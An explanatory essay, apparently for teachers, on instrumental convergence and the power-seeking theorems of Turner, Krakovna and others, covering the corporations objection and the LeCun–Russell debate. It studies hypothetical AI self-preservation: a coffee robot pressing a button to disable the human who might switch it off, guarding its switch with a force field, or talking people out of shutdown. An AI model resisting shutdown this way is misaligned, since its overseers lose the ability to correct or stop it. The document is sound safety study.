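Some critics use the likeness between corporations and AI to argue against AI risk. AI Impacts lists the objection that the argument about capable agents with the wrong goals also seems to apply to corporations, so the argument's defenders must explain why corporations aren't an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) had already made this objection by rewriting the whole argument with corporations in place of AI. In that version, corporations pursue goals that differ from ours and can do things no individual can, so we should expect them to gradually take control of the future. Grace says the rewritten argument points to real problems, but not ones we generally consider deadly to the species.

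The objection applies to the step from instrumental convergence to catastrophe. It doesn't count against instrumental convergence itself, since companies do seek money and influence. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Ten arguments* accepts the conclusion and says that some corporations could pose an existential risk if left unchecked. That raises the question of what checks corporations, and whether it would also check an AI system.

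Speed is a large part of the answer. Miles separates throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, from latency, the time a single response takes. Hiring raises a company's throughput, but the company still can't react faster than the people in it, so governments can sometimes keep up. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* makes the same point with an operating system, which no number of programmers could write in a minute. This is a good reply because it identifies a specific limit on companies that fast software wouldn't have.

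Copying is another difference. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out, a company may need years to train an expert, whereas a developer can replicate an AI system for the cost of the computing. Arbital goes further and supposes that the copies would cooperate perfectly. Unlike cheap copying, this is an assumption, and it could fail if each copy's goal referred to its own success.

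Companies far outperform individuals at work that can be divided into parts, such as designing an airliner, but do much less well at work that can't. Garry Kasparov, for example, won a chess game against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet. Miles simulated teams that keep only the best of their members' ideas. With one person's ideas averaging 100, he reports an average of about 125 for a team of 100 people and about 135 for a team of 1,000. The spread he says he used should give roughly 150 and 165, but the returns diminish either way. This explains why companies aren't superintelligent, but it doesn't show that AI systems will be, and Grace doubts that greater intelligence must beat money, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness.

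The remaining reply is that companies depend on people, and it may be the best of the four for now. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies serve human interests fairly well because they depend on human labour and spending. Pay for labour accounts for around 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending for around 70 percent. But they expect AI to weaken this dependence, and companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to those that don't. Dependence on people could then stop being a safeguard for corporations too.

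*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* treats companies run by AI as less worrying because governments could still dissolve them. This seems hasty, since dissolving a company doesn't stop a program running on somebody's computer. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, also expects AI agents to use contracts and courts for their own tasks and to help shape the rules that govern them.

These replies do explain why corporations haven't destroyed us, but Grace points out that they add premises to the argument for AI risk. If the difference lies in speed, copying, capability or independence from people, the argument has to include disputable claims about those features of future systems. A good student will ask about these premises, so a teacher who brings up corporations should have them ready.

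### A version for the classroom

A teacher could start with a monastery, a university and a newly founded lifeboat charity, ask what each is for, and have the class list what would help all three. The list will include savings, buildings, a good reputation and permission to operate. The lifeboat charity's treasurer then explains that she wants a reserve because donations may dry up in a bad year and the boats will still need fuel. The class then works out why the minefield charity should spend everything.

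The teacher should then explain what the example leaves out. These organisations consist of people who would refuse some orders and whom the law can punish, and the older organisations are partly just the ones that survived.

Then she replaces the treasurer with a program that manages the charity's money and has no goal except rescues at sea. It has the same reason to build up the fund, with no greed involved. The class can't tell whether it would take money from a hospital's account just from knowing that savings are useful. They would have to ask whether anything in its goal counts against theft, what it could expect to happen if it tried, and who could stop it.

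## Saying that the machine is indifferent, and how critics heard it

The program that manages the lifeboat charity's money isn't greedy or hateful. A teacher could let newcomers notice the lack of hatred for themselves, but many writers prefer to tell them outright. In the best-known attempt, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

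This sentence answers the malice misreading well because it denies the motive and gives another reason for the harm. But Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that could already build things atom by atom and rearrange the solar system with nobody able to stop it. He also said the outcome would be fatal if the AI chose without regard for what happens to living things and people. Quoting the sentence alone drops both conditions. A sensible newcomer may then ask why a machine would bother with the atoms in people when the planet has so many others.

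Yudkowsky's paperclip version is a partial answer. He challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of a list of claims he denied, and Caplan (2016) replied point by point. One item was about a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky's claim was that it doesn't hate you, but leaving you alive means forgoing the paperclips it could make from your atoms. This reasoning depends on the goal having no upper limit. A machine that only had to fill one box with paperclips would have no use for your atoms once it had enough wire.

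Caplan readily agreed with the plainly worded claim that AIs are not "automatically nice". But he found other phrases in the same list item, like "moral internalism is false", "sufficiently jargony" that he didn't know whether he agreed with them.

"Indifferent" can mean that a machine has no feelings about people, or that its final goal gives no weight to their welfare. A machine without feelings could still have a goal that gives weight to every human life. The argument for danger depends on the second meaning, and saying that a machine neither loves nor hates people does not show that engineers will build one whose goal ignores their welfare.

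### Ants in the way of a dam

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2015 answers to questions from Reddit users. One user, who taught AI, wrote that every class ended up having "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher would tell students that software has no motives or evil morality, and that the media had overblown the danger. Students who had read about Hawking's warnings would object. Hawking answered that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill that lies in the way.

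The answer suited the question well. The teacher had already stopped assuming that the machine was malicious, but was close to the opposite mistake of thinking that a machine without malice is harmless. The ant comparison addresses both errors, because most listeners have destroyed an ants' nest or walked over one and know they felt no hatred.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* uses the same dam example and calls the fear of machines turning evil a "red herring". In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark explains that the ants came to harm because your goals weren't aligned with theirs and you were more powerful than they were.

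A dam that floods an anthill shows harm without hatred, but a single project doesn't show instrumental convergence. A teacher can show it by adding a hospital, a car park and a football pitch, whose builders have different goals but all need cleared ground. The class should also discuss a builder who moves a road to spare a rare newt because the law protects it or the builder cares about it. Without that example, "too bad for the ants" makes the harm sound inevitable.

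The comparison with ants on a building site has a deeper fault. The engineer has no reason to think about the ants, because they can't switch off the bulldozer. But people can switch off a machine, so a machine that plans ahead may have to take account of what they will do. It could track their behaviour closely even if it gave their welfare no weight. The ant example therefore shows how a plan could harm people as a side effect, while the coffee robot example shows why a plan might be directed at them.

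The Independent ran Hawking's answer under a headline that said AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever". The article quoted his condition about goals, but the headline implied that cleverness alone was enough. The article also warned that computers might "kill us by accident", which isn't quite what Hawking described, because his dam builder knows about the anthill and goes ahead anyway.

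Hawking was less careful about drives. Another questioner asked whether an AI would have the urges to survive and reproduce that evolution gave living things. He replied that a designed AI can in principle have any goals but, crediting Omohundro, said that an extremely intelligent one "will probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources" as a step towards whatever other goal it had. That last qualification makes the statement accurate, but a listener who remembers only the drive will wrongly imagine a survival instinct in place of malice.

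### The verbs on the book's page

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same contrast on the online page about instrumental convergence that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "The issue is not malice, but indifference." They begin with drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel at some point. The example is good because it involves no opponent and nothing sinister.

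The page is also more careful about inevitability than the book's title suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares say that certain subgoals are useful for almost any goal, then explain that "almost" matters because a smarter-than-human AI that deeply cares about people isn't impossible. Their dire forecast is for a race to build superintelligences that don't care. Just before this, however, they describe the same behaviour as likely "regardless of what goals it's ultimately pursuing", and a reader has to notice that the later sentence corrects the earlier one.

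Between the opening and that correction, they describe an artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the language of human wishes. It "would like to survive", it "prefers" faster plans, and in a risky place it "urgently wants to be somewhere else". The word "desire" appears once in scare quotes, but "want" and "prefer" appear without them. They then do what they call a perspective-taking exercise, putting themselves "in the shoes of an entity that is at least as smart as us".

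The natural defence is that these verbs are shorthand for planning. "The ASI would like to survive" can stand for something longer: among the plans open to the system, those in which it keeps running more often lead to outcomes that its goal ranks highly. Yudkowsky and Soares give much of this translation themselves, since they say the ASI would like to survive even without an innate instinct, because otherwise its goals would probably go unachieved. The Future of Life Institute defends talk of goals in a similar way. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that its behaviour is easiest to explain as an attempt to hit a target, whether or not it feels anything. (A weapon is a poor choice for a class that already suspects malice. A satnav that finds a new route after a wrong turn would do as well.)

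Most of the page can be restated without attributing human feelings to the machine. Even "urgently" can mean that a plan loses value with delay. "Hierarchy of needs" is harder to restate because it jokingly refers to a theory of human motivation and suggests someone working up from hunger and fear to self-fulfilment.

So the verbs make the machine sound like a character again, though not a hateful one, and the subject matter makes that character menacing. A traveller who wants a plane ticket threatens nobody, but when a system "wants" to be rid of human interference, many readers will picture a prisoner or an enemy. They may supply the resentment themselves, since they would feel it in the system's place. Yudkowsky and Soares report a similar case, having met more than one person who feared an AI that would persuade humanity to die out over a century, and who thought the AI somehow wouldn't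 like a faster method.

An early disclaimer may not be enough to prevent this. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the chapter that contains the sentence about atoms, described a study by Barrett and Keil. Participants insisted that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about him, they put him in one place, doing one thing after another. Another group, who heard the stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in God's role, humanised it less, but still strongly. The study shows that people can sincerely reject a human picture of something and still use it. It concerned attention and location rather than motives, so it can't show that readers of the book's page end up picturing the machine as hostile.

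The same draft seems to warn against the 2025 exercise. Yudkowsky wrote that early biologists tried to predict evolution by putting themselves "in evolution's shoes" and produced a great deal of nonsense. The conflict is milder than it seems because natural selection doesn't plan, whereas the book's ASI does by assumption, and the book uses the exercise only to set a minimum for how useful the ASI's strategies would be. A human planner can reasonably find options that a better planner would also find. The exercise goes wrong when readers assume the ASI shares their feelings as well as their ability to plan.

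*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a companion page from If Anyone Builds It, rejects both the idea of an AI that hates us and the idea of one that merely misunderstands its instructions. It predicts an indifferent entity that might kill people "as a side effect or stepping stone". "Stepping stone" is valuable for teaching because it covers the harm that the ant analogy leaves out, where hurting people is part of the plan and looks much like hostility from the outside.

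### Bargaining with the paperclip machine

A reader who pictures the paperclip maximiser as a person may try to bargain with it, offering to make paperclips if it keeps us alive. A reader who knows some economics will cite comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Suppose the people in a valley could make 1,000 paperclips a year for the machine, in exchange for goods that take it almost no resources to make. Ricardo's principle shows that the machine would gain more by trading with them than by ignoring them. But the principle assumes that each side keeps its own land. If the machine could clear the valley and build a factory that produced a million paperclips a year, it would get more paperclips that way than by trading. A reader who concludes from Ricardo that the machine would trade has compared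 trade only with doing nothing.

Employees do the same when they tell the boss that a pay rise would be good for the company. It may be, but spending the money on new computers might be better. An employee who wants the rise is likely to respond by doubting the value of the computers. The appeal may still succeed in an office because the boss has sympathies and can be flattered, whereas a paperclip maximiser chooses actions only by how many paperclips they produce.

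One remedy is to replace the person in the example with a box that emits whatever electrical signals lead to the most paperclips. There is nobody inside to convince, so the learner has to ask which signals would produce the most.

This remedy can be overdone. The box has perfect foresight and, as described, no limits on what its signals can bring about, so the answer is bound to look bad for people. A weaker machine would have to account for the chance that an attack fails, and cooperation might then be its best option, as it might be for a time for Bostrom's pi calculator. The mistake is to say only that cooperation would be *good* for the machine. A student who argues that cooperation beats the alternatives is not bargaining and deserves a proper reply.

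### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

On 26 September 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued against fears of machines like HAL from *2001* and Skynet from the *Terminator* films. They said intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Animals evolved a survival instinct through natural selection, which AI systems never went through. Male orangutans sometimes fight over females, but the females, though intelligent, don't seek dominance, which suggested to Zador and LeCun that testosterone matters more than intelligence.

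This is a clear and mostly convincing correction of the drive misreading, but the article never mentions instrumental goals. A reader, Elliot Olds, raised them in a comment on LeCun's Facebook post about the article and wrote that he had never seen LeCun address the argument directly.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion. In it, Stuart Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between situations and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that however small the risk of being switched off, the best solution includes pressing the button, though the agent has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no built-in survival instinct.

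Russell's claim was about means, but the article had answered a claim about drives. LeCun then addressed means himself. He restated the argument correctly and gave five replies to different parts of it.

| LeCun's reply | The part of the argument it challenges | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Once the coffee arrives, the robot has no more reason to stay on | The goal reaches into the future | Goals that never finish |
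| Nobody sensible would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards | Nothing outweighs the reason to resist | Whether designers can think of the right safeguards |
| Designers can add new terms to the objective when problems appear | Nothing outweighs the reason to resist | Whether the machine would protect its present goal from the change |
| Machines are physically vulnerable | The further step to catastrophe | How capable the machine is, and where it runs |
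| A specialised machine could defeat a rogue one | The further step to catastrophe | Whether the defender has the right goal |

The reply about finished errands is correct, and a careful supporter of the thesis would agree. The reply about adding new terms is the most interesting, because LeCun's mechanism has to work even though an agent has reason to keep its final goals unchanged.

LeCun kept returning to the language of instinct, emotion and evil. He wrote that the robot's "self-preservation instinct" disappears after delivery, and he summed up his replies as protection against machines "turned evil". He later told Russell that arguing that emotions of survival lead to danger missed the point, although Russell had just denied that emotions were involved. LeCun also held that subgoals are weaker drives than hardwired objectives, because otherwise orangutans would dominate one another.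 But a solitary animal may gain very little from dominating others, in which case orangutans don't have that subgoal at all.

#### Is pressing the button really the best plan?

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is optimal. He argued that killing people is risky because other people will retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to be safe from retaliation could protect its switch with a force field and leave everyone alive.

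An example with invented numbers illustrates their disagreement. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is 1 percent. An agent that leaves the human alone can expect 0.99. If pressing the button has no downside for the agent, doing so raises the expected value to 1, so Russell is right about his model. But if pressing it creates a 5 percent chance that other people stop the agent, the expected value is 0.95, and the agent should leave the human alone. A force field that had no downside for the agent and harmed no one would again be worth 1.

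Russell replied that he had only described his model as he defined it, and that Zador was changing a 2 into a 3 and then denying that 2 + 2 = 4. Zador answered that if the task is to find two numbers that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 are a solution, but hardly a natural one. Russell's example proves that an agent can have a reason to remove a person without any hostile feeling, but not how often real circumstances would resemble the example. Zador's force field is a kinder means to the same instrumental goal, but as Russell noticed, it is also something to worry about, since it leaves people with a machine they can't switch off.

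#### Brakes

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that this was true but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, wondered why we would build a coffee machine that didn't share our values, though she called value alignment (getting a system's goals to match human values) a research challenge.

Russell answered that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising them years earlier. Russell took the change as proof that a large company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought it showed people noticing a bad side effect and correcting it, as they do with laws and contracts.

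Both readings fit the facts, but they differ on whether people could still make the correction if the system were much more powerful. LeCun eventually described the disagreement in much the same way, as one about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with bad objectives that nobody can modify. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. He added that mistakes had done limited damage while the agents making them were weak, and that stronger agents would leave less time to react.

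Hardly any of this depended on whether machines have instincts. LeCun also said that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where brilliant engineers set moronic objectives. He would have passed a test of whether he understood the argument, but a survey would have shown that it didn't worry him.

#### Turner's review

Alexander Turner, a researcher who had spent that summer trying to prove a version of the thesis, later assessed the exchange in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He disagreed with a suggestion that it might help orient newcomers, writing that it "may disorient a newcomer" and that he would never use it as an introduction. In his view, the participants never identified their real question. He thought they should have fixed an environment and their beliefs about the agent's likely objective, then debated the probability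 that seeking power would be its best course.

That diagnosis fits the argument over the button, where Russell gave an example and Zador wanted to know how typical it was. Turner often sided with Russell and Bengio, but he thought the article was right to ask why an objective that people choose must reward seeking power. He also found a logical error in its summary line. Evolution may produce a survival instinct, but it doesn't follow that nothing else can.

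Turner recommended a question that his own mathematics was built to answer, and he judged it as an expert reader, without having watched any newcomers try it. He has since added a warning on his site, TurnTrout, that the review treats reward functions (rules that score outcomes) as if they specified an AI's goals, which he now considers a misconception. His advice about beginners still seems right. Later in a course, a teacher could ask students to label each comment in the exchange as being about drives, means or safeguards.

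### Critics who grant the point about malice

People were still confusing the two conversations in 2026. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), a journalist asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is the argument about means, without its exceptions. Yet he had earlier said of a chatbot test, "They want to survive like we do", which undoes the explanation by likening the chatbots' motive to ours.

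The essay draws on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who argues that an AI would need something like a living body, one that must constantly maintain itself, before it could care about its survival. The essay concludes from his account that self-preservation can't be a subgoal. He may be right about caring, but that conclusion doesn't follow for a planner that keeps itself running only because its task requires it.

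In the same essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell addresses the argument about means, which she calls "very old". She says it rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works, because a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources. She is plainly right about people, but a supporter of the argument would reply that people have other values to hold them back, and would ask whether a given machine has such values.

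The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the fullest case of this kind in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, an essay that also appeared on Human Progress. He avoids the usual confusion about hatred, allowing that the argument "requires no malice, no lust for power, no emotions at all", but he still thinks the conclusion is wrong.

Boudry objects to how people use the word "goal". Human goals persist from one situation to the next, while a chess program's goal is confined to one game. He thinks people overlook the difference because until recently every agent they knew was a product of evolution. The chess program is weak evidence, since it can't make plans about being unplugged. His broader point is stronger. If a system's goal applies only while the system is running, and any new instruction overrides it, then shutdown doesn't thwart that goal. Boudry says designers should always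 write goals in this form.

But this is advice, and it doesn't settle whether designers will take it or whether training will reliably produce the goal they wrote down. Boudry also attributes to supporters the view that self-preservation is "an inevitable consequence" of enough intelligence, and some of them do say this. Bostrom's more cautious version is compatible with Boudry's own conclusion that a robust drive for self-preservation emerges "only under specific conditions", though the two would still disagree about how common those conditions will be.

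He suggests an extra safeguard, a clause that sets the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 10 and someone reaches for the switch. The robot gets 0 if it complies, because it delivers nothing, and the clause gives it 0 if it resists, so it has no reason to prefer complying. A penalty of −5 for resisting would give it one. But the robot could still get 10 by talking the person out of reaching for the switch, unless the clause counts persuasion as resistance. If it does, the designer has to decide which statements count as persuasion, such as whether the robot may mention that the coffee is nearly ready.

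## What the power-seeking theorems prove, with a small worked example

Turner asks how likely seeking power is to be an agent's best course. A class can work through this question on a whiteboard by counting cases for an example with three outcomes. The published theorems generalise that count.

### Three outcomes and a junction

In the theorems, an environment consists of *states*, the situations an agent can be in, and *actions*, which take it from one state to the next. A *reward function* gives each state a number and represents a goal. A *policy* specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible under a given reward function.

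A cart on rails can go left, where it ends at A, or right to a junction, from which it can go on to B or C. It can't reverse, and for now only its final stop earns a reward. We assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to A, B and C in every possible order.

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
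| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Going right is best in four of the six orders. This is because two of the three outcomes, B and C, lie to the right, not because either is better than A. Each outcome gets the top reward in two of the six orders.

Suppose instead that each reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each outcome still has the same chance of being the best, so going right is best with probability 2/3. We can also ask how much reward the cart can expect from each position. At A it gets whatever A happens to be worth, which averages 1/2. At the junction it can take the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. (The best of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1).)

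The fraction 2/3 has two meanings here, and students mix them up. It is both the chance that right is the better move and the average reward available from the junction. If the rewards ran from 0 to 10, the chance would still be 2/3, but the averages would be 5 and about 6.7.

If we rename A "switched off" and add outcomes on the right until there are nine, staying on is best with probability 9/10. With ninety-nine, the probability is 99/100. Nothing in the calculation makes being switched off unpleasant. It is as likely as any other outcome to have the highest reward, and when it does, the best policy is to switch off. Staying on is usually best only because it leads to more outcomes, any of which could have the highest reward.

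So far only the final stop has counted. In the full mathematics, an agent collects the reward of each state it passes through, and keeps collecting the reward of its last state at every later step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount rate* between 0 and 1, so at 0 only the next state counts. To make the two tracks equally long, we add a waiting point on the left before A and draw random rewards for it and the junction too. At a discount rate of 0, only the rewards of the waiting point and the junction matter, so the later choice on the right gives no advantage and right is best half the time. At 0.5, right is best about 62 percent of the time, and the figure approaches two thirds as the rate approaches 1.

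### How the theorems measure power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) aims to clarify a dispute about whether intelligent agents will seek power. Some researchers expect them to, while others think this expectation comes from seeing machines as people. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. By this definition, money usually gives a person power, and someone who is tied up has little.

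To measure the power of a state, start with a probability distribution over reward functions. For each reward function, work out the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, and then average the results. Turner and colleagues make two adjustments. They subtract the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there whatever it does next. They also rescale the total, which could otherwise grow without limit for a patient agent. With γ as the discount rate, the definition is:

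power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (best total from that state − reward of that state)

Suppose the cart is at the junction, γ is 0.9, B is worth 0.3 and C is worth 0.8. Going to C and staying there earns 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 converts this endless total back into a reward per step of 0.8, the reward at C. Averaged over all the random rewards, the junction has a power of 2/3 and A has a power of 1/2, as in the simple version.

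An action counts as power-seeking compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power as the other does. The formula contains no other agents, so it doesn't measure control over people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from anyone else.

They also point out that the definition counts you as able to win the lottery, because some policy would have you pick the winning ticket, though nobody would call that power. They therefore offer a second version for limited agents, which replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. An agent can gain power in this second sense just by learning.

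### What "most" means

Power depends on the distribution of goals used to calculate it. If every goal in the distribution puts all its reward at A, then A has as much power as any state could have. Turner and colleagues therefore justify calling the junction more powerful by comparing how many distributions give it more power than A with how many do the reverse.

Permuting a reward function means assigning its numbers to the states in a different order. When Turner and colleagues say that right is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that, among all the permuted versions of any reward function, right is the best first move in at least as many versions as any other first move is.

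The proof swaps the rewards of A and B. If left is strictly best, A has a higher reward than either B or C. After the swap, B has the highest reward, so right is best. Different versions that favour left remain different after the swap, so each is paired with its own version that favours right. The versions with the highest reward at C also favour right and aren't in any of these pairs, so more versions favour right than left.

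"Most" allows ties, and the margin can be small. If the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0 in some order, right is strictly better in one version, when B and C both have a 1, and the two moves tie in the other two. Left is never strictly better. The same kind of count works for whole distributions of reward functions, and Turner and colleagues use it to compare the power of two states as well as the two moves.

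Every permutation counts equally in the vote, regardless of how likely engineers are to give a machine that goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some permutations than others, since they usually try to write a good reward function.

### What the environment has to be like

The swap works because the right side of the track contains a copy of the left. If we relabel the waiting point as the junction and A as B, every step the cart could take on the left has a matching step on the right. Turner and colleagues prove that when one action's options include such a copy of another's, and the two branches stay separate, the action with more options tends to be optimal and to lead to more power. This holds at every discount rate. But few environments contain an exact copy, and Turner and colleagues call this kind of symmetry hard to satisfy.

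A second theorem has weaker requirements. It concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on where the agent remains in the long run, either in a single state or in a loop of states, not on how it gets there. If one set of these long-run possibilities contains a copy of a smaller set, and neither overlaps with the remaining possibilities, the agent tends to end up in the larger set.

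The result about shutdown follows from this theorem. If an agent could stay forever in any of several states, it will tend not to end up in any given one of them. This barely limits whether a robot visits an ordinary place, such as the middle of a room, because it can stand there for a while and move on. But a robot that has been switched off can't leave that state, so an agent that tends not to end up switched off must tend not to enter that state at all.

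Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but replace the normal scoring with any possible rewards. In one position, going left runs into a ghost and ends the game, while going any other way leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best for most reward functions, although most of them look nothing like the usual score.

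The theorems assume an agent that follows an exactly optimal policy in an environment with a finite number of states, which it can observe completely. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

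### When the more powerful move is usually wrong

The result is not true by definition, though a sceptical student may suspect that it is. If power means being able to achieve many goals, it seems to follow that an agent with an unknown goal will seek power. Turner (2022) gives a counterexample in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He describes an environment with uniform random rewards and a very patient agent, in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The action leading to the higher-power state is optimal with probability 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the other action.

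A railway journey can produce the same numbers. A traveller will settle in whichever of three towns is worth the most to her, and she cares only about which town she reaches and how soon. The central station has trains to all three, while her local station has trains to only two but gets her there sooner. The best of three random numbers averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so the central station gives her more power. But she already knows which town she wants. Two times out of three, the local station serves that town and going to the central station would only delay her.

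The two measures can rank actions differently. Power averages how well the agent could do, so one valuable extra option raises it, while the probability of being optimal counts only how often an action is best, by however small a margin. Turner calls the more powerful action a detour when it is less likely to be optimal.

The counterexample doesn't conflict with the theorems, because the two stations share destinations. At a fork where each branch leads to places the other can't reach, the branch with more long-run options tends to have more power and to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think forks like this are reasonably common where actions can't be undone, and switching off for good is an obvious case.

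### Agents that don't choose perfectly

No real system is perfectly optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, which can be a reward function or anything else that steers the result. For example, the procedure is *retargetable* from death to survival if we can rearrange any setting that makes it choose death into one that makes it choose survival.

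They return to Pac-Man with just three outcomes: being killed by the ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. They assign the values 10, 5 and 0 in all six orders, and a procedure that picks the highest value survives in four. This is the junction again, with death as A. But other procedures pass the test too:

- One ignores values and picks an outcome at random. It survives two times in three.
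- Another reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. It survives under five settings out of six.
- A third, which they call "stubborn", chooses death whatever its setting. No rearrangement changes its choice, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The random procedure has no goal, yet it results in survival more often than not because there are more ways to survive. A teacher should point this out, because it shows that the result comes mostly from counting outcomes rather than from anything resembling ambition.

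Turner and Tadepalli also show that having more possible swaps guarantees a stronger tendency, a question the earlier paper had left open. If every setting that leads to death can be rearranged into *n* different settings that lead to survival, with no duplicates among them, then at least *n* times as many settings favour survival as favour death. For the cherry and the apple, *n* is 2.

The larger set of options in the theorem need not involve survival or power. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first actions, one of which is "down". If the procedure takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other four actions as favour "down". The theorem becomes a result about power only when an agent reaches the larger set by staying alive or keeping its options open. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training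 methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since people want systems they can direct to many tasks.

### Agents whose goals come from training

The count so far includes goals that no training process would produce. Training a robot to deliver parcels, for example, rules out many of them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask how much of the result still holds after training.

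Krakovna and Kramar start from the fact that different goals can fit the same training behaviour. In the video game *CoinRun*, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which during training is always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour in training fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit an agent's training behaviour its *training-compatible goal set*, and they assume that the agent ends up with one of these goals at random.

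Suppose the parcel robot learned its job in one building and is then moved to another, whose rooms it has never seen. One of its actions is to switch itself off. Training did not constrain the rewards for the new rooms, so swapping those rewards among the rooms produces another goal that fits the training equally well. The swapping argument therefore applies again to the goals that training allows.

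In this model the robot collects a room's reward at every visit but the reward for being off only once. Suppose the lobby is three steps away and the robot can stay there once it arrives. With a discount rate of 0.9, going to the lobby and staying is worth 8.1 times the lobby's reward, while switching off immediately is worth exactly the reward for being off. If the reward is 5 for being off and 0.5 for the lobby, switching off is worth more (5 versus 4.05). If the two rewards are swapped, the lobby is worth more (40.5 versus 0.5).

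The argument can fail if the robot is less patient. At a discount rate of 0.5, the lobby visits are worth only half the lobby's reward. With rewards of 5 for being off and 4 for the lobby, switching off is worth 5 and the lobby visits are worth 2. After the swap, switching off is still better, by 4 to 2.5.

If *n* places in the new building pass this test, then for every goal that leads the robot to shut down, at least *n* goals lead it to stay on. With nine such places, at least 90 percent of the training-compatible goals lead the robot to stay on, leaving out ties.

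That figure rests on assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from the compatible set. Rewards can't be negative, and the agent must give enough weight to the future. It must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it knew in training. The shutdown state has to be new as well, which matters in practice because if people routinely switched the robot off during training, the reward for being off could no longer be swapped with the others, and the theorem wouldn't cover that robot. Krakovna and Kramar ask for further work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

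### Tarsney's version, and its limits

These theorems describe agents that collect rewards step by step. Tarsney wanted a more general result, so his agents make a series of choices, with chance events in between, and care only about the final outcome. He imagines a "random agent" whose goal nobody knows. He favours no outcome in advance and rules out no goal except indifference between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that the agent's scores for the outcomes are uniform or independent.

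An agent in this framework has more power if it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. "Wider range" can be defined in more than one way, and the strength of the result depends on the definition.

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and some more | More than half, but not certain |
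| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on it in any direction | Certain |
| The same as the first row, but only after outcomes trade places | At least half |
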